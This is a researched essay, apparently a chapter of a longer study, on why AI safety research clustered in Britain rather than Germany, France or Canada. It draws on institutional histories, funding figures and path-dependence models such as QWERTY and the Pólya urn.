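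In September 2025 Andriushchenko started an AI Safety and Alignment Group in Tübingen, according to Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*. The group belongs to both the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and has a particular interest in aligning autonomous AI agents. A second Tübingen group, led by Jonas Geiping, studies subjects including jailbreaks and data poisoning (TWIML, *Jonas Geiping*). Andriushchenko's group works explicitly on alignment at a leading German institution, but it opened 20 years after FHI.

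Donors had already tried to interest Tübingen in AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave the university $590,000 for Wieland Brendel's research on robustness and $300,000 for Matthias Hein's. It gave another $575,000 for Matthias Bethge's, describing robustness as a means to improve AI safety. Together these grants came to about three quarters of what it gave FHI for general support in 2017. As in Montreal, the money went to professors with established research programmes and did not lead to a separate safety organisation.

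Germany also had no company like DeepMind that wanted to build AGI and hired people who worried about it. A researcher in Stuttgart with a doctorate in robustness could join Bosch, which publishes a lot on AI safety in the broad sense, and work on products people were already using.

### The institute that left for London

The Foundational Research Institute started in July 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk*. The institute was based in Basel and then Berlin, and was part of the Effective Altruism Foundation, which coordinated the effective altruism movement in the German-speaking countries. It studied what its researchers call s-risks, futures that contain suffering on an astronomical scale. For example, in a conflict between two powerful AI systems, one might threaten to cause enormous suffering to make the other give in.

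The Effective Altruism Foundation was doing fairly well in Berlin, and neither a lack of money nor local hostility forced it to leave. In 2018 it had between 11 and 16 full-time-equivalent staff, of whom 5 to 9 worked for the institute. Its *Plans for 2019* reports reserves of $1.4 million, enough for 18 months, and more than $4 million a year raised for the movement's charities. The foundation had also just moved in with Benckiser Stiftung Zukunft, a major German foundation.

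Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* gives two reasons for the move to London. The organisation expected to attract and keep staff more easily there, and it wanted to work with researchers and effective altruist groups in London and Oxford. A year earlier it had admitted that it could not offer researchers the environment they would find at a university, an AI company or some other effective altruist organisations. It had also studied what makes research groups successful and concluded that its own researchers should work closer together.

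Moving was expensive because the organisation lost its free office space and had to pay London prices. Its budget rose from $925,000 for an expected 12 full-time-equivalent staff in 2019 to $994,000 for 7.4 in 2020, or from about $77,000 to $134,000 per person. The figures are not strictly comparable, because it had dropped some activities in between. Some supporters objected to the move and thought the organisation had not considered it carefully. It blamed this on its own poor communication. In March 2020 it changed its name, partly because British law restricts the word "institute" (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020).

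The move is about as close to an experiment as this history offers, because the organisation changed cities but kept its ethics, much of its staff and its main purpose. Its managers evidently thought that being near other safety researchers was worth a large increase in costs. But they decided this in 2019, when DeepMind already had a safety team in London and FHI was near its largest size. The move is therefore good evidence that an established centre attracts organisations from elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about why the centre formed in Britain.

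It is also unclear whether being in Germany kept the institute small. Its focus on suffering set it apart from people who mainly feared extinction, and it reported that the two groups hardly worked together until 2018. It was a private charity, without the university name that helped FHI. It also did not grow after moving to London, where it arrived with a team of six. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists it with 5 FTEs.

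The German-speaking movement probably lost more than those six jobs. In 2018 the foundation had begun handing its work with local groups to others, including the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. Students in Berlin or Munich could still join a local group, but after 2019 their most obvious employer was in London.

### University jobs and public pay

German academic rules are a plausible obstacle to an institute like FHI, but nobody seems to have documented a case in which they stopped one. German universities have few permanent research jobs below the rank of professor, and the law normally limits fixed-term contracts to six years before the doctorate and six after it. FHI's two- or three-year contracts would have fitted within those limits. Bostrom's lack of seniority would have been a harder problem, because he was 32 and had only a research fellowship when he founded FHI, and in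 Germany researchers usually need a chair or a Max Planck directorship to have the freedom to build a large group.

Germany generally forbids bodies that depend on federal funding to pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, warn that this could make it hard for the country's new safety institute to hire experts. They suggest setting it up as a state-owned company, like SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself when it needs to pay more and carry over 30 per cent of its yearly allocation into later years.

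Germany can make exceptions to its pay and hiring rules when its politicians want to, as SPRIND shows. British universities also have such rules, and Oxford's did FHI a great deal of harm. The German rules probably made a German FHI less likely, but they do not seem strong enough to explain its absence. Nobody seems to have asked a German university to set one up, and no German equivalent of James Martin offered to fund it.

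### The German government's late start

For most of this period, the German government's AI policy did not focus on the safety of advanced AI. An OECD review follows the six priorities of Germany's national AI strategy: skills, research, practical applications, work, regulation and society. It adds sections on the public sector, health care and the environment, but has none on the safety of advanced AI.

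Germany endorsed the plan for an international network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but took more than two years to set up its own institute. In spring 2026, *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, a paper from the German trustworthy-AI research centre CERTAIN, described the country as one of the few major AI nations without one. Some of the centre's people had helped draft a plan for such an institute. The question became urgent because Germans feared criminals could use Anthropic's Mythos to attack their banks.

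Germany's National Security Council approved a national AI safety institute on 8 June 2026. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, said it would follow the British model, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). But when the government formally announced its establishment in Berlin on 31 August, the institute had no permanent legal form and consisted of experts from the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency. The institute itself will not regulate anyone, but Pralle and colleagues point out that both of those bodies can enforce rules against companies, so developers might hesitate to show them an unreleased model.

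German experts also disagree about what the institute is for. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that Bitkom, the digital industry's association, wants it to study only the most serious threats from the most advanced models. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want it to also cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in jobs, health care and policing.

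Munich, Saarbrücken, Darmstadt, Dresden and Bonn all had supporters in the dispute over where to put the institute, and the government has not yet decided where a planned expansion will go. Germany deliberately spreads its federal institutions around the country, and its AI researchers are also more spread out than Britain's. This benefits the regions but makes it harder for researchers to meet or change jobs without moving house. Oxford and Cambridge are each about an hour from London by train, whereas Tübingen, Saarbrücken and Berlin are several hours from one another.

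The main German non-profit is Safe AI Germany (SAIGE), which Jessica Pu Wang, a mathematician, started in January 2026 with her own money. Foresight Institute's *Jessica Pu Wang* describes Germany before then as having no dedicated home for AI safety talent and research, which is true only if one leaves out the institute that moved to London. Wang was SAIGE's only full-time employee for the first six months, and it now has two. Its first training programme received 69 mentorship applications and had room for 22. Some applicants may live outside Germany because the programme is online, but lack of interest does not seem to be the main problem.

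### French laboratories and French sceptics

France's main AI companies, best-known schools and ministries are all in or near Paris, so its researchers don't face the distances that separate those in Germany. Meta has a well-known research laboratory in Paris, and Google's office there was one of the main sites of Google Brain before Brain merged with DeepMind. France also has its own developer of large models, Mistral. Carnegie Endowment (2024) cites a Stanford index that ranked France third for notable AI models, behind the United States and China.

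France had a stronger AI company than Canada or Germany, but it did not produce more safety research than they did. The people who led French AI mostly did not share Shane Legg's fears. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, won the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and is the best-known French researcher in the field. He has argued in public for years that fears of AI destroying humanity are unfounded, because intelligence does not make a system want to dominate anyone. Bostrom would answer that power is useful for almost any goal, but LeCun thinks engineers will be able to give machines goals that rule out seizing it.

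Arthur Mensch, who co-founded Mistral, is also sceptical of the danger from AI, according to *Introduction to French AI Policy*, a 2024 LessWrong post by someone then working with the French government on AI governance. In this respect Mistral, the most successful French AI company, differed from DeepMind in London, whose founder raised the danger with job applicants.

LeCun's opinions explain little about the years before ChatGPT, when nobody in Paris was trying to found a safety institute. Germany had no opponent of comparable fame, and it did not build a safety community either. Hinton and Bengio, like LeCun, did not think the danger was close before 2023, and FHI grew without their help. LeCun probably mattered more after ChatGPT, when the French government wanted advice.

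### From a government committee to the Paris summit

In 2023 Britain and France each asked a group of experts what to do about the new AI models. The British taskforce included David Krueger, Paul Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, who all took the risk of extinction seriously. In September the French prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, created a committee on generative AI that included LeCun, Mensch and Cédric O, a former digital minister who had invested in Mistral. Its co-chairs were Philippe Aghion, an economist who studies innovation, and Anne Bouverot, whose main worries about AI were bias and the concentration of power.

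The committee published 25 recommendations in March 2024. It dismissed most risks from AI, including catastrophic ones, and compared people's fears to earlier panics about electricity and trains. The committee worried most that France would fall behind the United States, and it called the situation "a race against time". This account comes from a LessWrong post by a member of the French safety community who thought the committee far too dismissive.

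France had taken a similar position on the European Union's AI Act, which the member states were negotiating in 2023. Mistral lobbied against rules for general-purpose models, and Cédric O worked to loosen them. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the foreign policy institute IFRI told RFI that France had wanted to protect "this French nugget". France also had a reason beyond helping one company, because Mistral releases many of its models openly and the French government has long seen open software as a way to depend less on American firms. Safety researchers worry about open models because nobody can withdraw one after its release, even if it turns out to be dangerous.

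France agreed to host the next full summit after Bletchley Park and Seoul, and put Bouverot in charge. The organisers renamed it the AI Action Summit and made safety and security one of its five themes. Shortly before it opened in Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, published a commentary titled "Au Revoir, global AI Safety?", according to Longterm Wiki's *The Paris Summit*.

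The French government did create a body to test AI, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), which opened on 31 January 2025, ten days before the AI summit in Paris (LNE, 2025). INESIA combines the work of the national measurement and testing laboratory (LNE), the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and a government unit that studies digital platforms. LNE had relevant experience, having carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems in areas such as language processing and robotics. But INESIA is not a separate legal entity, and when the Centre for Future Generations compared safety institutes in 2024, it found the funding of INESIA's predecessor unclear. The British government gave its institute a large new budget and hired outsiders for it, whereas the French government mainly coordinated people it already employed.

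France had a centralised state and a government interested in AI, but its ministers took advice from different people. The LessWrong author thought the main problem was that hardly anyone in France had made the case for safety, and that the government could be persuaded. Institut Montaigne, one of the country's most influential think tanks, did make the case. Its *Investing in Safe and Trustworthy AI* urged the government to make France a world leader in safety research and to recruit researchers from abroad with a call "at the highest level". But it was one organisation, whereas researchers in Britain had been lobbying the government on existential risk since 2014.

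### Small groups and foreign donors

France's two dedicated safety organisations both grew out of EffiSciences, a group that trained students in socially useful research. Siméon Campos, one of the group's co-founders, started SaferAI in 2023. SaferAI rates how well AI companies manage risk and helps write the technical standards for the AI Act. By its own account, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) followed in March 2024. The whole French safety community had only about 20 people at around that time.

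| Organisation | Country | Started | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | France | 2023 | 14 FTEs (2025) |
| CeSIA | France | 2024 | 7 (2026) |
| INESIA | France | 2025 | From four existing bodies |
| AI Safety and Alignment Group, Tübingen | Germany | 2025 | Unclear |
| SAIGE | Germany | 2026 | 2 full-time (2026) |
| German AI Safety and Security Institute | Germany | 2026 | From two existing bodies |

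The first figure comes from the 2025 headcount and the CeSIA figure from the CV of its director, Segerie (2026). The three non-profits in the table have 23 people between them, little more than half the staff of GovAI. The table leaves out some smaller efforts, such as PRISM Eval, a French company that tests advanced models.

With few people, CeSIA teaches accredited courses on AI safety at two of France's most prestigious universities. It also created ML4Good, a ten-day training camp that organisers have since repeated more than 20 times around the world, and coordinated an international call for limits on AI. The call's signatories include 12 Nobel laureates, according to CeSIA's *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*. CeSIA's experience suggests that at least some French institutions are willing to hear about catastrophic risk, since officials, regulators and even Mistral came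 to its round tables.

Most of the donors CeSIA lists are foreign. They include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the British-based Longview Philanthropy, a Swedish foundation and Effektiv Spenden, a German charity that directs donations to effective causes. German donors were therefore paying for AI safety work in Paris while Germany had no national organisation of its own.

France spent most of its public AI money on things other than safety research. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* puts the country's planned public investment in AI at €4 billion. The state spent €1.1 billion between 2023 and 2025 to spread AI through the economy, according to a report by the national audit court on the official site Vie publique. Private money has also gone to sceptics of AI risk. AMI, a start-up formed around LeCun, raised €900 million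 in 2026, according to CeSIA's *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions*.

Some French specialists also go abroad, though nobody seems to have counted them. Tom David worked at Institut Montaigne, co-founded PRISM Eval and trained with MATS in Berkeley. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative now has a page on him, *Tom David*. One career is weak evidence, but it fits what the Center on Long-Term Risk said about where the colleagues were.

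### Philosophy, history and attitudes to risk

Another explanation is that Germans and the French think differently from the British about ethics and science. Utilitarianism has been much more influential among English-speaking philosophers, and Parfit's way of comparing disasters by the number of lives lost can seem cold to people from other traditions. In Germany, the Nazis' crimes also made people suspicious of anyone who weighs lives against one another or wants to improve the human species.

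In 1989 protests led German hosts to cancel lectures by Peter Singer, whose drowning child argument later helped to start effective altruism. Singer holds that parents should sometimes be allowed to end the life of a severely disabled newborn, which reminded his critics of the Nazi murder of disabled people. A German university might well have found FHI's first large project, on human enhancement, too controversial in 2006.

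Germany and France both had a philosophical case for taking human extinction seriously that did not depend on utilitarianism, but neither had an institute that hired young people to apply it to AI. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that humanity has a duty to continue existing, and that people should give bad forecasts more weight than good ones when a technology could threaten that existence. He wrote the book in German, and it was widely read in Germany, especially by environmentalists. In France, Jean-Pierre Dupuy argued in 2002 that people should treat a future catastrophe as certain in order to prevent it.

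The Foundational Research Institute is also evidence against a strict version of the cultural explanation. It worked on an unusually stark form of consequentialist ethics for six years in Switzerland and Germany, found donors, and shared offices with a respectable foundation. But it was small and private, and might have met more resistance inside a public university.

Other cultural claims rest mainly on anecdotes. Robert Kralisch, who organises a training programme called AI Safety Camp, wrote that German culture discourages people from taking risks with their careers. Another supporter wrote that the brain drain had been "massive lately". Both were recommending that donors support SAIGE, and neither gave figures. SAIGE worries that German engineers may mistake AI safety for dull compliance work, because the word *Sicherheit* usually suggests industrial safety or data protection to them.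 This is plausible, but the wording would be easier to change than the lack of jobs.

Public opinion does not explain the difference either. French voters were less enthusiastic about AI than French ministers. In a French poll that CeSIA commissioned, 42 per cent wanted to pause AI development or slow it significantly, and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. CeSIA campaigns for stricter rules, and the wording of a question can change the answer considerably, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

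Institutional differences explain both cases better than cultural ones. Neither country had a lasting university institute for catastrophic risk before 2023, a large AI company with a founder worried about AI risk, or a group of safety researchers whom ministers already knew. Culture may have made each of these less likely, but there is little evidence that it did.

### Safety work under other names

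Some Germans and French people would dispute the comparison and say that both countries do a great deal of safety research under other names. DFKI's *IASEAI’2026 Conference* introduces research on safe AI by pointing out that algorithms already influence who gets a loan, what news people see and how the police work. In France the usual phrase is "trustworthy AI". According to ActuIA's *After ChatGPT, SNIA review as of December 7, 2024*, a government progress review claimed European leadership in trustworthy AI because France had won a place in each of five European tenders for AI testing facilities.

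This objection is partly right. The headcount includes no German universities, although Tübingen has at least one group that plainly belongs in it. Work on robustness also helps prevent misuse, since a model whose safeguards fail when somebody changes the tense of a request could help a terrorist. German and French research has added to what is known about how AI systems fail.

A broader count would probably not put Germany ahead either. Suppose each article in ETO's data took one person a year. Germany's 2,588 articles over six years would then represent about 431 full-time researchers, and Britain's 2,471 about 412. Adding the 265 people at dedicated British organisations gives Britain 677. This counts some people twice, because some of those 265 wrote some of the articles, but Britain would still lead unless they wrote about 60 per cent or more of the British articles. France, with 1,159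 articles, would be well behind both.

The larger difference is that a robustness specialist at Bosch and one at DFKI may both do excellent work without ever applying for the same job or discussing how an AI system might escape human control. At AISI or Apollo Research, that question is part of the job. Germany could move some of its specialists into this work quite quickly if the new institute pays enough. Proposals for the institute's budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, similar to the £66 million that AISI receives, but the government has not yet said how much it will spend.

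## Whether the outcome hung on a few people

Canada, Germany and France all had researchers who could have worked on AI safety, but nobody there built an early institute that lasted. A handful of people in Britain did, so Britain's position as the second centre could be partly luck. If a donor had spent his money differently in 2005, or DeepMind's founder had moved to California in 2014, the second centre might now be in Montreal or Zurich, or might not exist.

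### How a small lead can last

Economists call a process path-dependent when events far in the past, including chance ones, can strongly influence its outcome. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses the keyboard as an example. An American inventor arranged the letters in roughly their present order to stop an early typewriter from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 of these machines in the United States, and rival machines soon offered more sensible layouts. But typists then learned to touch-type on QWERTY. Employers bought machines that typists could already use, and new typists learned the layout that most employers had. By the mid-1890s QWERTY was becoming the standard, although newer machines no longer needed it.

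David identified three conditions for this kind of lock-in. The parts of the system have to fit together, as a typist's skill fits one keyboard layout. The system has to become cheaper or more useful as more people adopt it. And people's investments have to be hard to reverse, as typists' training was, because relearning a layout was harder than rearranging the keys. A research centre meets the first two fairly well, because researchers need employers and colleagues who understand their work, and both are easier to find where the field is already large. It meets the third less well, because although moving a family abroad is expensive, researchers such as Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving have done it more than once.

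Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modelled the same process with two technologies and two kinds of buyer, but cities and researchers can take their place. Suppose half of all researchers would rather live in London and half in Berkeley, and that they arrive in random order. Living in the preferred city is worth *a* to each of them, living in the other is worth *b*, and every colleague in a city adds *r*. A researcher will then choose the less attractive city if its lead in colleagues, *L*, is large enough:

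*L* > (*a* − *b*)/*r*.

If living in their preferred city is worth an extra £20,000 a year to researchers and each colleague is worth £500, they will switch when the other city is more than 40 colleagues ahead. At first the lead goes up and down by chance. Once it passes 40, even people who would prefer the other city join the leader, and the lead can only grow. If extra colleagues made a city less attractive, for example by pushing up rents, leads would shrink and early accidents would not matter.

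Taken literally, this model rules out a second centre, because everyone ends up in one place. *Silicon Valley Locational Clusters* (Arthur, 1989) found that this is certain to happen if the benefits of clustering have no upper limit, but that several places may share the industry if there is a limit. Britain has kept a large community despite the much bigger one in the Bay Area, so probably either the benefits of extra colleagues level off or visas and families stop many people from moving. Both explanations would allow a second centre, but they do not explain why it should be in Britain.

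### Researchers in an urn

A simpler model, the Pólya urn, shows how much difference a few early people can make. Each newcomer to a field picks one of two places, with a probability equal to that place's current share of the researchers. If each place starts with one researcher, the first newcomer is equally likely to choose either. The chosen place then has two of the three researchers, so the second newcomer goes there with probability 2/3. The probability that both newcomers choose the first place is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probability that both choose the second is also 1/3, as is the probability that they choose different places.

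The pattern holds however many people arrive. After 100 newcomers, all 101 possible splits between the two places are equally likely. Each place's share eventually settles, but it is as likely to settle near 5 per cent as near 50 or 95. Two identical places can end up very different in size simply because of where the first arrivals went.

A small lead changes the odds a great deal. Kattuman and Lewis (2007), in *A Diagnostic for Lock-in*, set out the general result, which the mathematician George Pólya proved in 1930. If the first place starts with five researchers and the second with one, the probability that the first place's long-run share is below *x* is *x*⁵. It therefore ends up with the majority with probability

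1 − (1/2)⁵ = 31/32,

or about 97 per cent. It has a 41 per cent chance of ending up with more than nine tenths of the field. For comparison, FHI had a director and three salaried researchers in its early years, when hardly anyone else in Europe worked on the subject.

The odds also depend on how strongly each arrival attracts others. If every newcomer brings four friends, the chance that the place with five researchers ends up with over nine tenths of the field rises to 63 per cent, but its chance of a majority falls to 87 per cent, because the first few arrivals can overturn its lead.

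The urn model explains why an early lead tends to last, but not how Britain got one. It is a poor model of donors and founders because its newcomers copy whoever came before them, whereas James Martin and Jaan Tallinn chose what to fund. Arthur assumed that nobody tries to influence the result, and David pointed out that if people look ahead, a system can win just because they expect it to. In the model, a place with no researchers never gets any, but founders can start somewhere new. Detroit had no car makers when the American car industry began, and Yoshua Bengio opened LawZero in a city with almost no dedicated safety jobs.

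### Four decisions

Four decisions probably did most to create and extend that lead. How much each one mattered depends on what would have happened without it, how close that came to happening, and whether somebody else would have done the same job later.

**Martin funds Bostrom.** Ough calls Martin's gift a "stroke of luck". Former FHI staff say that Oxford seated Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner for donors and that Martin was captivated, but Ough warns that this story is second-hand. Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner took place when, and says there was no single turning point. The two men had also met before. According to Sandberg, Martin regarded this as a "make or break century", so he was likely to listen.

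Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in all, and FHI received less than 2 per cent of that in its first several years. So if FHI had not been founded, Oxford would most likely still have got the money and spent Bostrom's share on another institute in Martin's new school. That could easily have happened, since Bostrom was a junior researcher whose subject had no academic standing. Sandberg writes that the "most surprising thing is that the institute ever started".

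Nobody was obviously ready to replace Martin. The Uehiro Centre might have employed Bostrom for a few years on the European Union's human enhancement project, but that would not have given him an institute or much time for AI. Tallinn, the most plausible later donor, only discovered the subject in 2007 and started funding Cambridge in 2012. Without Martin, AI safety research in Britain would probably have been delayed by at least five years, and Bostrom might by then have been a professor in another country.

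**Hassabis stays in London.** When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the obvious alternative to staying in London was a move to Google's headquarters in California. Hassabis was in a good position to refuse, because Facebook and Elon Musk had also wanted the company. He also believed that AI should have more than one centre. Ahmed reports that he told a London audience that the people who make AI should not all come "from 20 square miles of the U.S." No published account suggests that Google insisted on a move, so it probably never came close to happening.

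If Hassabis had agreed to move DeepMind, nobody else in Britain could have taken its place. No other British company of that size was trying to build AGI, and DeepMind did not yet have its safety team, which would probably have started in California. The decision depended heavily on Hassabis, but he had wanted to build the company in London from the beginning. Chance played a bigger part earlier, when Shane Legg took a research post at the same London institute as Hassabis.

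Of the four decisions, Tallinn's to back Cambridge depended most on chance. If he and the philosopher Huw Price had not shared a taxi in Copenhagen in 2011, they might never have discussed AI. Tallinn would still have given money to the field, but more of it would probably have gone to FHI and to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute in California.

Tallinn's involvement is also the easiest of the four to replace. Martin Rees, the third founder of the Cambridge centre, had argued in a 2003 book that civilisation had no better than even odds of surviving the century. He had the reputation to start a centre without Tallinn, and two other donors gave money soon after the Cambridge centre opened. Without Tallinn, Cambridge might have had to wait a few years, and the Leverhulme Trust might have made its £10 million award to a different proposal.

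In 2023 Rishi Sunak listened to his advisers. The alternative was to rely on the British government's policy of leaving AI to existing regulators. Other advisers might have dismissed most of the dangers, as France's expert committee did. Sunak was prime minister only because Liz Truss, who had beaten him in the 2022 Conservative leadership contest, resigned after a few weeks.

Sunak could fairly easily have found other advisers in London with similar views, because FHI, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had trained enough people. A prime minister with the same interest would have been harder to find. But later prime ministers kept AISI, and the United States, Canada, France and Germany all set up some kind of safety institute between 2023 and 2026. Britain would most likely have got one without him too, perhaps a year or two later and with less money. Hiring would also have been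 harder by then, because other governments would have been looking for the same few people.

The 2025 headcount gives a rough idea of how much depended on each decision. For each one, the table leaves out only the organisations that resulted fairly directly from it.

| Decision | Organisations removed | FTEs removed | British FTEs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin funds Bostrom | GovAI, Forethought | 48 | 217 |
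| Hassabis stays in London | Google DeepMind | 40 | 225 |
| Tallinn backs Cambridge | Both Cambridge centres | 28 | 237 |
| Sunak listens to his advisers | AISI | 75 | 190 |
| All four | All of the above | 191 | 74 |

By this count, Britain would still rank second if any one of the four decisions had not been made. Without all four, it would have 74 FTEs to China's 45, but that lead is too small to trust because the count misses many Chinese groups. The count also omits indirect effects. The Center on Long-Term Risk, for example, moved from Berlin partly to be near the researchers subtracted in the table. Without Martin's gift, GovAI and Forethought would probably not exist, and Tallinn's Cambridge centre would have had to find a different administrator. The early decisions, especially Martin's, therefore mattered more than the table shows.

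### Why Britain might have done it anyway

Someone who thinks individuals mattered little can accept all of this and still say that Britain was bound to produce people like them. It has several of the world's best universities within about an hour of London, which also has the government, the investors and most of the press. It also attracts ambitious foreigners. Bostrom, Legg and Ord all came from abroad, and Tallinn stayed in Estonia but spent part of his money in Britain. On this view, if these four had never taken an interest in the country, others would have.

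This argument gets its strength from repetition. Suppose a country gets ten chances to start a lasting institution, each with a 20 per cent chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰,

or 89 per cent. Every one of the ten could look like a lucky accident to the people involved, although the country as a whole was very likely to succeed. And Britain did not succeed only once. Between 2005 and 2012 people started FHI in Oxford, DeepMind in London and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, all with different main backers.

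The successes at FHI and Cambridge were connected, because FHI lent Cambridge its administrator. But DeepMind owed very little to FHI, since Legg's interest in advanced AI predated the institute and the company's first large investment came from California. Two largely independent starts within five years are hard to dismiss as luck, and they are the best evidence that the outcome did not depend on a few people.

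But Canada had most of the same advantages. Its universities are excellent, it admits many immigrants, and Geoffrey Hinton, who was born in London, made his career in Toronto. Canada's capital is a few hours from its main AI researchers, but Paris has government, universities and AI companies in one city, and Britain still has more than ten times as many safety researchers as France.

Zucker and Darby (2007), in *Star Scientists, Innovation and Regional and National Immigration*, followed 5,401 of the world's most cited scientists from 1981 to 2004. Britain lost 27 more of them than it gained, the largest net loss among 25 leading countries and 4.6 per cent of the scientists in the study who had ever lived there. This suggests that Britain could not count on keeping the people it attracted. The figures do not directly contradict the argument, because they cover established researchers in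 other fields, while Bostrom and Legg were at the start of their careers.

Britain's general advantages made it likely that somebody there would start something important, but did much less to determine that it would be about human extinction. Most of Martin's money went to other subjects, and without Bostrom all of it might have gone to them. The universities, the immigrants and the capital city would have been just as useful to a British centre for climate science or drug discovery.

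### What one scientist can do for a place

Biotechnology offers better evidence on whether individuals affect where a field grows, because it involved many more people. Lynne Zucker, Marilynn Brewer and Michael Darby studied 327 "star" scientists from the field's early years. NBER's *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology* defines a star as someone who, by 1990, had recorded more than 40 genetic-sequence discoveries or written at least 20 articles reporting them. The stars were 0.7 per cent of the authors in this area but wrote 17.3 per cent of the articles.

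In both the United States and Japan, new biotechnology firms tended to open where and when star scientists were working, even after the researchers allowed for research funding and the state of the local economy. In a later study of six areas of technology, Zucker and Darby also allowed for the patents and highly cited articles in each place, to separate the effect of having the scientists there from the effect of their discoveries. In most areas, places with more stars still gained new firms faster.

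Californian firms gained little from being near a star scientist unless they worked with one. A typical firm that had written no articles with stars added 80 workers between 1984 and 1989, while a firm with two joint articles added 341 and a firm with five added 734. Google DeepMind's offices in Montreal and Paris likewise seem to have done little for safety research nearby.

European biotechnology is a reason not to expect too much from talented individuals. Europe had 32 per cent of the star scientists but only 9 per cent of the stars who ever worked with or for a firm. The United States and Japan together had 90 per cent of that group, and Zucker and Darby suspect that these two countries were friendlier to scientists who wanted to start companies. *Growing Silicon Valley on a landscape* (2003) describes a computer simulation in which early entrepreneurs may matter even more than early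 investment, because other people see and copy them. A simulation only shows that this could happen, but the result fits Montreal's experience before LawZero.

These studies cannot fully separate cause from effect, since stars may choose places that are about to do well. The economist Pierre Azoulay, with Graff Zivin and Wang, avoided much of this problem in *Superstar Extinction* (2010) by studying 112 leading life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. They compared these scientists' co-authors with similar co-authors of stars who lived. After the deaths, the co-authors' published output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The loss depended much more on how similar their research was to the star's than on whether they worked nearby.

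A later article, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), examines how the deaths of 452 star scientists affected their subfields. After a star died, collaborators published less in the subfield, but scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more, and their articles were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading scientist who was still alive.

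The biotechnology and mortality studies suggest that individuals matter most when a field is new and few people have the necessary knowledge. Zucker and Darby say that once many people know the new methods, access to star scientists is less essential, but the firms already gathered in a place tend to keep the industry there. Life scientists work in large, well-funded fields, where someone is usually ready to take over. In 2005, so few people worked on catastrophic risk from AI that losing Bostrom would probably have done far more damage than losing an average star in these studies.

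### After FHI

FHI's closure is a rough test of whether the British centre still depended on its origins. If it did, it should have shrunk as the institute declined, whereas a locked-in centre should have survived, just as the QWERTY layout outlasted the typewriter jams it was designed to prevent.

British AI safety research easily survived the decline of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The university froze the institute's hiring in 2020, and by June 2022 it had shrunk to its 2017 size, according to Ough. Over roughly the same period, Conjecture, Apollo Research, the London Initiative for Safe AI and the government's AI Safety Institute opened. By 2025 these four had most of Britain's technical AI safety staff, measured in full-time equivalents.

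FHI's people and work had also moved elsewhere. Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift had created, and Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that tries to build safe AI. GovAI had already left. At a pub gathering that former staff call the wake, Ord said FHI had lasted far longer than the three years of its original funding. He thought perhaps nothing would replace that kind of organisation, and that this might be all right.

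The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is not a clean test of whether British AI safety research depended on a few people. ChatGPT appeared and government funding began while FHI was shrinking, and the resulting growth could have hidden the damage. The university also closed the institute gradually, which gave people time to find other jobs. Nor can we tell from the field's survival alone whether Britain's early lead had become self-sustaining or Britain would have succeeded without it, because Oxford, Cambridge and London would have attracted researchers in either case.

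The reasons people gave for coming help separate the two. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepted much higher costs to be near other safety researchers, and the founders of the London Initiative for Safe AI chose a city where AI companies and potential recruits already were. Good universities alone would not have given them those reasons. David notes in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path-dependent processes vary in how far they lock in, and Britain's lock-in seems moderately strong. It drew an organisation away from Berlin but did not prevent Irving and several colleagues from starting Resolution with a main office in Berkeley.

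The date of FHI's closure matters too. In 2012 Britain had no GovAI or AISI, DeepMind had no safety team, and the Cambridge centre was only just starting, with FHI's help. If Oxford had closed FHI then, most of its staff would have had to leave Britain or change subject. By 2020 they had several other employers within about an hour's travel. At some point between those dates, probably around 2018, AI safety research in Britain stopped depending on the institute that had started it. The early accidents therefore seem to have had a large effect on how the field began in Britain but very little on whether it lasted.
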